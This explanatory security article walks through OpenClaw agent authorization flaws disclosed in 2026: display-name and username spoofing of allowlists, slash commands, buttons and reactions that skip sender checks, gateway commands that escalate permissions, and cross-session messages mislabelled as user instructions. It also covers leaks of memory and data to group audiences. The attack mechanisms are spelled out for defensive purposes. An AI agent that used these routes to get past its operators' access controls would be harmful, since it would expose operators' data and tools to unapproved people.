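Organisations use Nextcloud to run their own file storage and chat. OpenClaw connects to its chat service, Talk, through an optional plugin. OSV's *Nextcloud Talk allowlist bypass via actor.name display name spoofing* (2026) reports that versions of this plugin up to 2026.2.2 accepted a display name as proof of identity (GHSA-r5h9-vjqc-hq3r). The maintainers fixed the flaw, which has a CVSS 4.0 score of 9.3, in version 2026.2.6.

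Suppose Ana's agent is on Nextcloud Talk, and she has entered `ben` in `allowFrom` because that is Ben's permanent ID on the server. Carl, another user of the server whom Ana has never approved, changes his display name to `ben`. His next message arrives with these values:

`actor.id = carl, actor.name = ben`

Suwansathit and colleagues reproduce the function that checked them, `resolveNextcloudTalkAllowlistMatch`. It looked for the sender's ID on the list, and if that failed, it looked for the display name on the same list. Leaving aside the wildcard, the rule changed as follows:

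`before: allow if actor.id ∈ allowFrom or actor.name ∈ allowFrom`

`after: allow if actor.id ∈ allowFrom`

Under the old rule, Carl fails the first comparison and passes the second. Ana had correctly entered Ben's stable identifier, but her entry was plain text with nothing to mark it as an ID, and the code compared it with both kinds of value. Carl could get past the lists for direct messages and for rooms in the same way.

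The programmers had accepted names on purpose. The function labelled each match as `wildcard`, `id` or `name`, and the automated tests confirmed that matching by name worked. To fix the flaw, the maintainers removed the display name from the function's inputs and from the three places that supplied it. They also removed the `name` label. OpenClaw is written in TypeScript, whose compiler checks such labels, so any code that still expects a match by name now produces an error before the program runs.

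### A username that changes hands

Telegram usernames carry a different risk because they can change owners. Only one account can hold `@ben` at a time, so Carl can't copy it while Ben has it. But Ben may give it up or transfer it to another account. If Carl then claims it, he also gets whatever access Ana gave to `@ben`, even if he didn't know about the agent when he picked the name. Ana isn't notified of the change, and her list looks the same as before.

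OSV's *OpenClaw Telegram allowlist authorization accepted mutable usernames* (2026) lists this flaw as GHSA-mj5r-hh7j-4gxf, with a CVSS 4.0 score of 6.9. It affected OpenClaw up to version 2026.2.13. The old code had the same structure as the Nextcloud function: it tried the numeric ID first and then the username, ignoring capitalization and accepting entries with or without the `@`. Operators who had entered only numeric IDs were safe, because a Telegram username has to start with a letter and so can't equal a user ID.

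The flaw therefore affected operators who had listed usernames, which the code's descriptions of `allowFrom` and `groupAllowFrom` told them they could do. According to SentinelOne's *CVE-2026-28480*, those descriptions stated that the lists took "user ids or usernames". An automated test quoted by Suwansathit and colleagues passed only if the agent accepted a group message from someone whose username was on the list. When the maintainers fixed the flaw, they reversed the test's expected result, so it now passes only if the agent ignores the message.

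Since version 2026.2.14, the Telegram adapter has accepted only numeric IDs. That change alone would have locked out everyone an operator had listed by username, so the maintainers extended the repair command `openclaw doctor --fix`. It looks up the Telegram account that holds each username in the configuration and replaces the entry with that account's number. The command needs the credentials of the operator's Telegram bot and can't resolve every name. OpenClaw's security audit now warns about any entries that are still not numeric.

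The conversion can also make an old mistake permanent. Telegram can only report who holds `@ben` today, who may not be the person Ana meant when she wrote it. If Carl claimed the name before she ran the command, her list now contains Carl's number, which looks no different from the correct entries. She can avoid this by confirming each number with the person concerned, but that makes the automatic repair much less convenient.

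### Groups with the same name

In allowlist mode, OpenClaw's Zalouser adapter treated a group's display name as its identifier and accepted any group whose name matched an entry in the configuration. The flaw (CVE-2026-32975, score 6.9) let anyone create a second group with the same name and send messages from it to the agent, according to the security company Mondoo. Wiz's *GHSA-f5mf-3r52-r83w* lists versions up to 2026.3.11 as affected.

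Suppose Ana has listed her group "Family" by name as an accepted group. Carl creates another group called "Family" and gets the agent's account into it. The adapter finds the name on Ana's list and treats Carl's group as hers. The sender check could still stop him, so the attack also required permissive sender rules, according to OSV's *OpenClaw's Zalouser allowlist authorization matched mutable group names by default* (2026).

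Ana could have met that condition without knowing it, because the Zalouser adapter also had the flaw described in the previous section, in which listing a group without naming any senders opened the agent to every member of that group. The maintainers fixed that flaw only after version 2026.3.24. Until version 2026.3.12 fixed the name matching, an operator who entered only "Family" may therefore have opened the agent to any group with that name, even with `groupPolicy` set to `allowlist`.

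Carl may not have needed the exact name either, because the adapter also matched slugs. A slug is a simplified form of a name, usually in lower case and with hyphens instead of spaces and punctuation. "Book Club" and "book-club!" may both become `book-club`, so several names can satisfy one permission.

An earlier flaw on Discord had the same cause. GitLab's *OpenClaw has a Discord `allowFrom` slug-collision authorization bypass* (2026) explains that different user tags, the handles that Discord users find each other by, could become the same slug and match an `allowFrom` entry meant for someone else. Discord keeps the tags distinct, but OpenClaw removed some of the characters that distinguished them.

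Loose comparison can defeat even a check that uses phone numbers. AISLE, the security company whose researcher reported the Nextcloud Talk flaw, found that OpenClaw's voice-call extension compared only the endings of numbers and accepted callers with an empty caller ID. The two errors are probably related, because most programming languages treat any text as ending with an empty text. If so, a caller who withheld their number could match any approved number. AISLE rates this flaw (GHSA-4rj2-gpmh-qq5x) at 9.4 out of 10.

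### Entries that don't specify what they name

Someone who already has access can also use a name to gain extra rights. OpenClaw's `toolsBySender` setting lets an operator give different tools to different people in the same group. Each rule has a key that identifies a person. In affected versions, the key was untyped text, so the same word could match one person's identifier and another person's display name.

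Suppose Ana now allows Ben to use the agent in G, but reserves the shell command tool for herself under the key `ana`. If Ben changes his display name to `ana`, he may get her tools. Vibe Security Radar's *GHSA-wpph-cjgr-7c39* (2026) gives the flaw a low score of 2.5. That seems mild for an agent with powerful tools, although Ben must first be an accepted sender.

The maintainers fixed this by adding a type to the key. An entry such as `id:ana` matches only an identifier, and one such as `name:ana` matches only a display name. The operator can still choose to match by name, but can no longer do so by accident. A typed entry would also have protected Ana on Nextcloud Talk, where the code could not determine that `ben` was an ID.

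Vibe Security Radar, a database that looks for AI-written code behind published flaws, traces this one to a January 2026 change. The change lists Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code as a co-author, and its tests used untyped keys such as `alice` and `admin`. A language model did the tracing, and the evidence it cites is in the tests rather than in the code that matched the senders. The tests do show that untyped keys were the expected format from the start.

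### The disclosures of June 2026

The Telegram fix in February did not change the other adapters. According to CybersecAsia, researchers disclosed on 3 June 2026 that attackers could still use display names to take over trusted identities on several platforms. IANS's *OpenClaw Zero-Days Allow Attackers to Hijack Agents Across Messaging Platforms* (2026) credits the discovery to Philip Garabandic, a security engineer at TikTok. According to Help Net Security's *AgentGG*, he leads development of AgentGG, a tool whose AI agents search source code for particular kinds of flaw and read the surrounding code to confirm each finding.

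VPNCentral's *Five OpenClaw Flaws Let Attackers Hijack Trusted AI Agent Access* gives the fullest account, drawing on an analysis published by InfosecWriteups. AgentGG turned earlier OpenClaw advisories into search patterns, one of which found the same error in the adapters for Slack, Discord, Matrix, Zalo and Microsoft Teams.

By then, an adapter might correctly compare stable identifiers whenever a message arrived. The error VPNCentral describes happened earlier, when OpenClaw started up and converted the names on the allowlist into identifiers. If Ana had written `ben` and Carl had taken that display name before a restart, the conversion could go wrong:

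`Ana's entry: ben`

`lookup at startup: ben → Carl's ID`

`list while running: {Carl's ID}`

From then on, the adapter correctly compares IDs, but the list contains the wrong one. Ben may lose his access, or he and Carl may both have it. Carl can change his display name back and keep his access, because his ID stays on the list until the next restart. Checking current display names is therefore not enough, so VPNCentral advises operators to search their logs for unexpected sender IDs attached to trusted names.

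`openclaw doctor --fix` performs nearly the same conversion for Telegram, but it runs when the operator asks for it and looks up usernames, which only one account can hold. The adapters repeated the conversion at every start using display names, which several people can share, so each restart gave an impostor another chance.

According to SecureLayer7's *OpenClaw Slack allowFrom Authentication Bypass via Mutable Display Names*, OpenClaw instead compared the display name with the list when the message arrived, so Carl would not have had to wait for a restart. The advisory, as OSV reproduces it (GHSA-c29c-2q9c-pc86), states only that an account could match an entry "through mutable display metadata", which fits both versions.

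The accounts agree that, most importantly, the operator had to have entered a name where a stable identifier belonged. On Slack, the name could be in `allowFrom` or in a particular room's `users` list. Carl also needed an account that could reach the agent, such as one in the same Slack workspace, and he had to know or guess the approved name. If VPNCentral is right about the mechanism, OpenClaw also had to restart after he changed his name.

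The Slack advisory and the Matrix advisory (CVE-2026-53811, reproduced by Corgea) recommended that operators list stable user IDs until they could update. Operators who already did this were apparently safe, unlike those who did the same on Nextcloud Talk in February. People approved by pairing should also have been safe, because the pairing store holds their identifiers.

The maintainers fixed Slack in version 2026.5.3, along with Zalo, where a contact could take an approved person's name, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-53857* (2026). They fixed Matrix in 2026.5.7 (VulnCheck's *Privilege Escalation via Mutable Display Names in Matrix allowFrom*) and Microsoft Teams in 2026.5.12 (VulnCheck's *OpenClaw MS Teams &lt; 2026.5.12 Authorization Bypass*). A separate advisory, also reproduced by Corgea, covers display names and global names on Discord (CVE-2026-53849). The CVSS 4.0 scores are 8.6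 for Slack and Zalo, 7.7 for Matrix and only 2.3 for Teams, although the descriptions are almost the same.

IANS called the flaws "critical OpenClaw zero-days". A zero-day is a flaw that becomes known, or that attackers use, before a fix exists. According to their version numbers, the fixes for Slack, Zalo, Matrix and Teams date from May, before the disclosure on 3 June. None of those four flaws has a severity score of 9 or higher, the range rated critical. On 15 June the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation of the Slack flaw, according to GCVE's *CVE-2026-53823*. The press accounts are more useful for understanding how the flaws work than for judging how serious they are.

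### What operators gained from names, and what the fixes cost them

Operators write names because they know people by name. Ana knows `@ben`, but she has probably never seen his numeric Telegram ID, which the app doesn't normally show. Using names lets her finish the list in a few seconds and makes it easier to review. Six months later she can see at once that Ben has access, whereas she would learn very little from a column of nine-digit numbers and could easily overlook a wrong digit.

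This argument is weaker for Nextcloud Talk and Matrix because their stable identifiers can be readable. Ana could have had a list she understood without accepting display names. Pairing also removes much of the difficulty in direct messages, because the agent takes Ben's identifier from his own message. For groups, Ana still has to find his number and enter it by hand.

The risk of this convenience depends on who can take the name. In a family's Slack workspace with five trusted members, a display name is probably good enough. In a company workspace with hundreds of employees and guests, everyone can see their colleagues' names, so an approved name is easy to find and copy. On Telegram, anyone in the world could claim a released username. The possible damage also grows with what the agent's tools can do, because Carl gets whatever access Ana meant for Ben.

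The fixes require Ana, as the operator, to collect people's Slack IDs, which they can find in their profiles, and replace each name on her lists with the matching ID. Until she does, the agent may ignore people she has approved. SecureLayer7 notes that operators who can't make the change can turn name matching back on with a setting called `dangerouslyAllowNameMatching`, but this restores the old risk.

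This trade-off is reasonable for most operators. Ana has to replace each name only once, and if she forgets Ben, he will soon tell her that the agent no longer answers him. But if the agent accepts Carl in Ben's place, Carl has no reason to complain, and the mistake can last for months.

Ana could keep her lists readable by putting Ben's stable identifiers in an access group called `ben` and using that name in her settings. Carl could still call himself `ben` on Slack, but only Ana could change which accounts her entry refers to.

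## Which ways into the agent skip the check that ordinary messages pass?

A chat service sends the agent more than text messages. When Ben presses a button under one of the agent's messages or adds a thumbs-up, Telegram reports each action as its own kind of event. Slack and Discord also let a bot register slash commands, which reach the agent as structured data. An adapter usually has a separate function, called a handler, for each kind of event. The handler for text messages may compare the right identifier with the right list, but Ben can still reach the agent through another handler that lacks the check.

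The principle of complete mediation would rule this out. Saltzer and Schroeder state it in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 paper on computers with many users: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." They write that the system therefore needs a reliable way to identify the source of every request, and they advise scepticism towards programs that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check.

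In OpenClaw, an adapter checks whether the sender may give commands and records the result in the message's `CommandAuthorized` field, which later code relies on. If one handler sets that field wrongly, the later code can run a command for someone who has no permission to give it.

### Slash commands

Slack slash commands skipped this check in OpenClaw versions up to 2026.2.13 when `dmPolicy` was set to `open`. OSV's *OpenClaw Slack* (2026) reports that under this policy the slash-command handler treated every direct-message sender as authorised (GHSA-v773-r54f-q32w, CVE-2026-28392). Suppose Ana chose this setting so that anyone in her company's workspace could ask the agent questions, but reserved commands for a few people. The agent would ignore a text command from Carl, who isn't one of them, but would run the same command if he sent it as a slash command.

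The handler treated permission to talk to the agent as permission to command it, much like the wildcard flaw that gave members of the public owner permissions. Since version 2026.2.14, it has computed `CommandAuthorized` with the same logic as the other ways into the agent. GitHub scores the flaw's severity at 4.8. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-28392* (2026), the security company VulnCheck first submitted a rating that works out to 9.8. A day later, it withdrew the claims of harm to confidentiality and availability, which lowered the score to 7.5.

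On Discord, the handler left out the conversation. Discord has group DMs, private chats among several people outside any server, and an operator can list the ones where the agent may work. Suppose Ana has approved Ben and listed one group DM. If he writes to the agent in another, it should ignore him. In versions up to 2026.3.28, however, slash commands and autocomplete skipped the list of group DMs, according to GCVE (GHSA-rvvf-6vh3-9j43, CVE-2026-41348):

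`text message: allow(sender, channel, account, conversation, action)`

`slash command: allow(sender, channel, account, action)`

Discord's autocomplete shows suggestions while someone types a command. The bot supplies these suggestions, so its autocomplete handler can reveal information before anyone sends a command.

The maintainers fixed the flaw in version 2026.3.31. They considered its impact limited because only people already authorised on Discord could exploit it, and doing so didn't give them a higher level of trust. That assessment is reasonable if Ben only resets a session, but less so if his command makes the agent post to people Ana never meant to include.

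Two later flaws also involved slash commands. The security company OffSeq reports in *QQBot pre-dispatch slash commands could skip allowFrom checks* (2026) that the adapter for QQ, a Chinese messaging service, handled some commands before normal message processing, and that those commands could skip `allowFrom` until version 2026.4.27 (GHSA-77pv-3w4q-vrj5). Corgea reports that, until version 2026.5.6, native commands, which a bot registers with the messaging service, could also run without the check that reserves some of them for owners.

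### Buttons and forms

Telegram sends the agent a callback each time someone presses a button on one of the agent's messages. The callback contains that person's user ID and a short piece of data that the agent attached to the button. In a group, everyone who can see the message can press its buttons, so the callback handler must check that the person who pressed the button is approved, even if an approved person asked for the buttons.

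OpenClaw's Telegram handler checked callbacks in direct messages less strictly than ordinary messages. OSV's *Telegram DM-Scoped Inline Button Callback Authorization Bypass* (2026) explains that people could change a session's state without meeting the normal pairing requirements. OSV lists the fix in version 2026.3.25, but GitLab lists it in 2026.3.28 for the corresponding GitHub advisory (GHSA-j4c9-w69r-cw33), so relying on the later version is safer.

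A check can also run too late. According to OSV's *Unauthorized Action Execution via Callback Dispatch* (2026), OpenClaw versions before 2026.3.22 could pass a callback to the code that carried out the action before they had finished validating the sender. Ordinary Telegram messages had a milder form of the same problem. GitLab reports that the agent downloaded photos and other media from strangers and wrote them to disk before checking whether to accept the message, so a file could remain on disk even when the agent correctly refused the message it came with.

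After these repairs, buttons could still bypass `commands.allowFrom`. In versions before 2026.5.6, a Telegram callback could mark the person who pressed as an authorised sender before the code applied the list, according to GitLab (GHSA-w5ww-7chg-mxcq, CVE-2026-53807):

`intended order: press → check commands.allowFrom → authorised or refused`

`affected order: press → authorised → commands.allowFrom has no effect`

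Suppose Ana has reserved commands in G for herself, and the agent posts buttons there for changing its settings. The agent would ignore Ben if he typed the command to change a setting, but it might make the same change if he pressed the button. Saltzer and Schroeder warned about this kind of remembered result, but here the code recorded that the check had passed before making it.

The flaw scores 8.6 on CVSS 3.1, based on an attacker who needs no existing access. That fits a public group better than a private chat where only Ana sees the buttons. According to the advisory, the effect depends on the operator's configuration. Corgea repeats the advisory's recommendation to restrict command callbacks to trusted chats until the update.

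Slack sends the agent an event when someone presses a button, submits a form or closes one. In versions up to 2026.2.24, the agent could accept these events before it had fully checked the sender. An unapproved member of a shared workspace could then add text to an active session, though the flaw did not by itself give access to the host, according to cvelogic's *Slack interactive callbacks could skip configured sender checks in some shared-workspace flows* (2026). On Microsoft Teams, before version 2026.3.25, people outside the allowlist could use the buttons for rating the agent's answers to record feedback on a session, according to OSV's *Authorization Bypass in Microsoft Teams Feedback Invoke* (2026).

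### Reactions, edits and threads

A stranger's thumbs-up can become input for the model. If the operator has enabled reaction notifications, OpenClaw turns each reaction into a system event, a notice that the gateway adds to the session. The GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw's Telegram message_reaction authorization bypass allows unauthorized system-event injection* (2026) reports that OpenClaw did not check who sent Telegram reactions from version 2026.2.17 until 2026.2.25. Even if an operator had set `dmPolicy`, `allowFrom`, `groupPolicy` and `groupAllowFrom` correctly, those settings would not have stopped a stranger's reaction.

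Discord had the same gap for reactions in direct messages, and the maintainers closed it in the same version. GitHub rates the Telegram flaw as high, whereas OSV's *CVE-2026-32028* (2026) gives the Discord flaw a score of only 3.7. The low score seems more accurate for both, because Carl can choose an emoji and when to add it but can't write an instruction. The risk would be greater if Ana had set up an automation triggered by reactions.

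Slack also notifies the agent when people join or leave a room, edit or delete a message, or copy a reply from a thread into the main conversation. In versions up to 2026.2.25, the handlers for these events checked the room but did not consistently check the person. According to the GitHub Advisory Database, the maintainers then routed the events through one shared function that decides whether to accept them. Edit and delete events don't always identify the sender as clearly as new messages do, so the function refuses them if it can't establish who sent the message.

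OpenClaw 2026.3.1 added support for reactions on Feishu, a workplace chat service from the Chinese company ByteDance. This time the handler shipped with a safeguard. According to the release notes, it drops any reaction it can't verify and converts the rest into ordinary incoming messages.

Threads can bring in text from people who never addressed the agent. When an approved person replied in a Slack thread, the adapter fetched earlier messages from the thread and gave them to the model. Before version 2026.4.2, it included messages from people the allowlist excluded, according to GCVE. Those people could not start the agent this way, but the model would read their messages when an approved person did. The Teams adapter had a similar flaw (OSV, CVE-2026-41365).

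### Stop phrases and private topics

Some control commands don't begin with a slash. If the agent starts deleting the wrong files, Ana may write "stop", and OpenClaw treats such phrases as requests to abort the task. In versions up to 2026.2.26, it accepted them from anyone who could message it. OSV's *OpenClaw has an unauthorized sender bypass in its stop triggers* (2026) also reports that unauthorized senders could use `/models`, which displayed information about the agent's models and authentication (GHSA-8m9v-xpgf-g99m, score 6.9).

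Since version 2026.3.1, the agent has checked the sender of stop phrases and of requests for the list of models. If anyone could stop the agent, Carl could interrupt every task Ana starts, and a task that stops halfway can leave files in a bad state. The argument for letting anyone stop it is that a bystander in G may notice a mistake before Ana does, and stopping a task is usually safer than continuing it.

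The same release let operators give each topic in a Telegram direct message, which is a thread within the private chat, its own allowlist and `dmPolicy`. For example, Ana could let Ben discuss travel plans with the agent in one topic but keep him out of another. According to OpenClaw's release notes, a topic's rules must apply to messages, callbacks, commands and reactions. If a programmer added the rules only to the message handler, Ben could still press a button in the closed topic. Each new kind of restriction therefore has to be added to several handlers.

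### Commands from inside the gateway

Control panels and other programs can connect directly to the gateway, without going through a messaging service. Each has named permissions that limit what it may do. `operator.write` lets a program send chat messages, `operator.approvals` lets it approve waiting actions, and `operator.admin` lets it change the configuration.

Suppose Ana connects a dashboard and gives it only `operator.write`. The gateway rejects the dashboard's direct requests to change the configuration, but a chat message can also contain a command. PT Security's *PT-2026-26501* (2026) explains that `chat.send`, the gateway's function for sending messages, ran slash commands with `CommandAuthorized` already set to true. In versions up to 2026.3.2, the dashboard could therefore change the configuration by sending `/config` in a message, if Ana had enabled that command (GHSA-hfpr-jhpq-x4rm).

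| Request from the dashboard | Permission the gateway required |
|---|---|
| Change the configuration directly | `operator.admin` |
| Send `/config` as a chat message | `operator.write` |

The `/approve` command had already caused a similar problem. According to GitLab, a program without the `operator.approvals` permission could approve or reject waiting actions because the command forwarded the decision through an internal connection with greater privileges. The gateway checked that connection's permissions instead of the requesting program's.

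The maintainers fixed these commands at different times. Version 2026.3.7 began requiring `operator.admin` for changes through `/config` but still let programs with `operator.write` read the configuration. Version 2026.3.22 added the requirement for changes through `/acp`, which manages sessions with other agents, according to OSV's *OpenClaw's mutating internal ACP chat commands missed operator.admin scope enforcement* (2026) (GHSA-3w6x-gv34-mqpf). Version 2026.3.24 added it for `/allowlist`. That command had lacked the check since January, and the commands for managing plugins and external tool servers got the check before it did, according to GitLab (GHSA-vqvg-86cc-cg83).

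The delay for `/allowlist` was especially unfortunate because that command edits the lists that other checks depend on. A program with permission only to send messages could add Carl to `allowFrom` or the pairing store, and every adapter that read the changed list would then accept him, as it was designed to. According to a second advisory, in GitLab, such a program could also change `groupAllowFrom`. An attacker still needed a program that the gateway had already authenticated, so a stranger on Telegram could not use these flaws directly.

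The new checks applied to commands from internal programs, but they could be skipped when a session had inherited a delivery route to an outside service, for instance when its replies went to Telegram. If the dashboard sent a command into such a session, the gateway could treat the command as if it had come from that service and fail to require the higher permission, although the request still came from a program with `operator.write`. Corgea gives this flaw a score of 8.8 and lists version 2026.5.18 as the fix (GHSA-hw9r-h9mr-4jff). The flaw affected approvals as well as changes to plugins, the configuration, allowlists and `/acp` sessions. A check on the change itself would have worked whatever route the command took.

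### The records of September 2026

On 26 September 2026, VulnCheck published records of two more missing checks, both fixed in version 2026.8.1. The first (CVE-2026-100575) concerns multi-person direct messages on Slack. According to OffSeq's *Missing Authorization in openclaw slack* (2026), participants not on the sender allowlist could trigger the agent and use tools and data meant for approved users. If Ana started such a chat with Ben, Carl and the agent, Carl could give the agent work even though Ana had never approved him.

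In this case a plain message was enough to get past the allowlist. A multi-person direct message is private but has several members, so the programmers may have applied neither the rules for one-to-one conversations nor those for groups, although the record includes no cause. The vulnerability's CVSS 4.0 score of 8.7 assumes serious harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability, which is plausible only if the agent has powerful tools.

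The second record (CVE-2026-100582, score 7.1) concerns what the agent reads after accepting a request. OffSeq's *Missing Authorization in openclaw msteams* (2026) covers the adapters for Microsoft Teams, Feishu, Matrix and Google Chat. An operator can limit the rooms from which the agent may read messages, reactions, pinned items and member lists. The adapters did not enforce that limit when a request named a particular room.

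Suppose Ben may use the agent in G on Teams, and the agent's account also belongs to a management room that Ana has excluded from reading. Ben could name that room and ask for its messages. Teams would supply them because the agent's account is a member, and the adapter would pass them on. The agent would have checked Ben correctly, but complete mediation also requires a check on the room. According to Corgea, an earlier advisory, CVE-2026-53815, reported that requests to read messages could skip the allowlist that applied to normal delivery.

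The table compares the main cases in the order of their fixes.

| Event or request | Expected check | Actual check in affected versions | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slack slash command under `dmPolicy=open` | Permission to give commands | Permission to send direct messages | 2026.2.14 |
| Telegram reaction | Sender's permission in that chat | No sender check | 2026.2.25 |
| Slack edit, deletion or membership change | Room and sender | Room, but not consistently the sender | 2026.2.26 |
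| Stop phrase or `/models` | Sender's permission | No sender check | 2026.3.1 |
| `/config` change through `chat.send` | `operator.admin` | `operator.write` and whether `/config` was enabled | 2026.3.7 |
| Internal `/acp` change | `operator.admin` | No check for `operator.admin` | 2026.3.22 |
| Internal `/allowlist` change | `operator.admin` | General command permission | 2026.3.24 |
| Discord slash command or autocomplete in a group DM | Sender and group DM | Sender only | 2026.3.31 |
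| Telegram button press | `commands.allowFrom` | Sender marked as authorised before the list applied | 2026.5.6 |
| Message in a Slack multi-person direct message | Sender allowlist | Allowlist not enforced | 2026.8.1 |
| Request to read a named room on Teams, Feishu, Matrix or Google Chat | Allowlist of readable rooms | No check of the named room | 2026.8.1 |

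## What can go wrong in a group when every sender check works?

A sender check determines who may ask the agent for something, but in a group the answer also reaches people who didn't ask. If Ana asks in G when her next medical appointment is, the agent correctly accepts her request, reads her calendar and posts the date where the other 39 members can see it. This can happen without any of the flaws described so far.

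### The finance chief's agent

Kolhe (2026), in *When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces, Authorization Must Follow the Audience*, gives the example of a finance chief who puts an agent in a shared Slack room. The agent signs in to the company's systems with the chief's credentials, so it can open pay data, board papers and personnel records. A junior analyst in the room asks about the third-quarter budget for pay, and the agent does the following:

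1. It finds budget spreadsheets, pay plans and a schedule of executive salaries.
2. The company's systems check whether the finance chief may open these files, and allow it.
3. The agent writes an answer from the files and posts it in the room.

The analyst now knows the chief executive's salary, and so does everyone else in the room.

Nothing checked whether the analyst was allowed to see the salaries, or whether the other people in the room were. Adding a check on the analyst would stop this request, but the finance chief could ask the same question in the same room. The chief is allowed to see the files, so the agent would answer, and the analyst would still learn the salary.

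The example is hypothetical. Kolhe connects it to four critical flaws from 2025 in products from Anthropic, Microsoft, ServiceNow and Salesforce, but these are weak evidence for it because none involved colleagues learning each other's secrets from an agent in a shared room. In three, the data went to an outside attacker, and in the fourth, the attacker impersonated a user.

### Whose rights should count?

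An agent could apply one of three rules before it uses a document in an answer. If *R(p)* is the set of documents that *p* may read, the rules are:

`agent's rights: document ∈ R(agent)`

`requester's rights: document ∈ R(requester)`

`common rights: document ∈ R(p) for every person p who can read the answer`

Under the last two rules, the agent must also be able to open the document. The table applies them to the salary schedule, which the finance chief may read but the analyst may not.

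| Rule | The analyst asks in the room | The finance chief asks in the room | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's rights | The agent posts the salaries | The agent posts the salaries | None |
| Requester's rights | The agent refuses | The agent posts the salaries, and the analyst reads them | People can't get answers from files that are closed to them |
| Common rights | The agent refuses | The agent refuses | The person with the fewest rights limits everyone |

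Kolhe recommends common rights. The OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for online sign-in, similarly recommends in *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) that an agent's permissions be consistent with those of the people who will receive its output.

In Kolhe's design, before the agent retrieves anything, the system works out which files everyone in the group is allowed to open and gives the agent a temporary credential for only those files. The agent therefore never fetches a salary schedule that some members aren't allowed to see. This is safer than searching a finished answer for secrets, because a filter would have to recognise the salary however the model phrased it.

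Kolhe leads product strategy for AI agents at the identity company Okta, and Okta's version of the article recommends its products for this task. The argument for common rights doesn't depend on those products, but the claim that software can compute those rights in milliseconds comes from a company that sells such software.

The rule also has practical problems. In a room of forty people, the staff handbook could be almost the only document that everyone may read. The finance chief couldn't use the agent to discuss salaries with a deputy while an analyst who isn't allowed to see them was in the room, though the agent could send the answer privately. The company also needs accurate records of what each person may read. Many services show earlier messages to people who join later, so an answer that was safe when the agent posted it can still reach someone who shouldn't see it.

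OpenClaw essentially uses the agent's rights. The operator can approximate the other two rules by restricting tools for particular senders and groups, but each restriction applies to a whole tool. If Ana lets the agent read her calendar in G, she can't use these restrictions to separate her lunch plans from her medical appointments.

### What the agent remembers

Document permissions don't cover what people tell the agent. For example, if Ben mentions in a private chat that he is looking for a new job, the agent may save that to its memory.

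Liu (2026), in *Authorization Before Context*, proposes storing each remembered item with its audience, the people who were present when the agent recorded it. The agent may use the item later only if everyone who can now read the conversation belonged to that audience. Liu always counts the owner as part of it, so Ben's remark has the audience {Ana, Ben}:

`Ben's private chat: {Ana, Ben} ⊆ {Ana, Ben} → the agent may use the remark`

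`Ana's private chat: {Ana} ⊆ {Ana, Ben} → the agent may use the remark`

`group G: {Ana, Ben, 38 others} ⊄ {Ana, Ben} → the agent may not use it`

Information can therefore move from a larger audience to a smaller one within it, but not the other way. For example, Ben can ask privately about something the agent learned in G. A system that labelled memories only with a user's name would give Ben's private remarks and his messages in G the same label, so it couldn't tell them apart.

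If the agent can't tell who is present, it assumes that anyone might be and uses only public information. This could happen often on services that don't give the agent a group's full member list.

The rule sometimes withholds information that everyone in a group already knows. Suppose Ana tells the agent the date of a party in a private chat with Ben and again in one with Carl. In a group chat with all three, the agent can't use either record, because Carl wasn't in the first chat and Ben wasn't in the second. Liu accepts this limitation because an agent that tried to infer shared knowledge would sometimes guess wrong and leak a secret.

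The same rule limits the harm someone can do by planting false information in the agent's memory. The information can't reach people outside its original audience, but it can still mislead those within it, including the owner.

Liu tested the rule in 79 invented scenarios, and no forbidden item reached the model's input. In all 16 cases with an unclear audience, the agent used only public information. As Liu acknowledges, these results follow from how the rule works, so the test mainly confirms that the program applies it correctly. It doesn't measure how useful the agent remains. Summaries were difficult because a summary of one person or topic can mix facts from several audiences. The system withheld such summaries from everyone except the owner.

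According to Liu, OpenClaw and Hermes control who may talk to the agent but then use one global memory for all conversations. In OpenClaw, only private chats share a history by default. *From Laptop to Organization*, by the United Nations University, therefore overstates the problem when it warns that the default session mode puts all conversations into a single context, where one user's history, files and access keys become visible to another.

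### Reading and writing in someone else's session

Ana gave Ben a separate session to keep their private histories apart, but OpenClaw's session tools let the model list other sessions, read their transcripts and send messages into them. These tools suit a single operator who wants to ask on Telegram about work the agent did on Slack. But if Ben asks the agent what it discussed with Ana, the model could use the same tools to fetch her transcript.

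GitHub's *OpenClaw session tool visibility hardening and Telegram webhook secret fallback* (2026) reports that, in versions up to 2026.2.14, OpenClaw's session tools could reach more sessions than some operators intended (GHSA-6hf3-mhgc-cm65, score 6.9). The advisory describes the risk as low for operators who run a single agent or trust all their users. Version 2026.2.15 added the setting `tools.sessions.visibility`. Its default, `tree`, let a session reach only itself and the sessions it had started.

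By September 2026 the default had changed to `all`, according to OpenClaw's *Trust model*. This lets any agent that has tools and runs outside a sandbox read every session on the gateway, including other users' transcripts. The maintainers had restricted much the same access in February, but they don't consider the current behavior a vulnerability, because they expect everyone who shares a gateway to trust one another.

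Ana's separate sessions determine which history the model receives automatically, but under this default the model can still fetch the other session's history. To prevent that, she would have to set the visibility to `self` or `tree`. The value `agent` probably wouldn't help, since she and Ben use the same agent. Running Ben's session in a sandbox would stop it from reading hers, but other agents outside a sandbox could still read his.

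Writing into another session caused a separate flaw. A conversation that goes to a language model labels each message with a role, such as `user` for the person giving instructions. GitHub's *OpenClaw inter-session prompts could be treated as direct user instructions* (2026) explains that OpenClaw stored messages from other sessions with the role `user` and no record of their origin (GHSA-w5c7-9qqw-6645). If Ben got the agent to send an instruction into Ana's session, it would look there as if a user had written it directly:

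`Ana writes: role = user`

`another session sends a message: role = user`

GitHub rates the flaw as high severity. Security engineers call this a confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its legitimate authority for someone who lacks it. Since version 2026.2.13, OpenClaw has recorded the origin of such messages and added a label that the model can read. The messages still have the role `user` because model providers expect that format. Code can now distinguish Ana's messages from those of another session, but the model must still interpret the label correctly.

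### Shared sessions in OpenClaw 2.0

OpenClaw 2.0, released in August 2026 as version 2026.8.1, lets several people work with an agent in the same session. According to OpenClaw's *Multi-user mode*, each session has a creator, an owner who is currently responsible for it, and a list of participants. A session can be shared, read-only, open to suggestions, or a draft, which other people don't see in their sidebars but administrators can still see.

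OpenClaw's documentation calls ownership, sidebar visibility and online status "usability features, not security boundaries". Some settings do restrict people. For example, if an administrator removes Ben from a session, OpenClaw stops the work he started there. But hiding a session from Ben in the control panel gives Ana little protection if he can ask an agent with shell access to open the underlying files.

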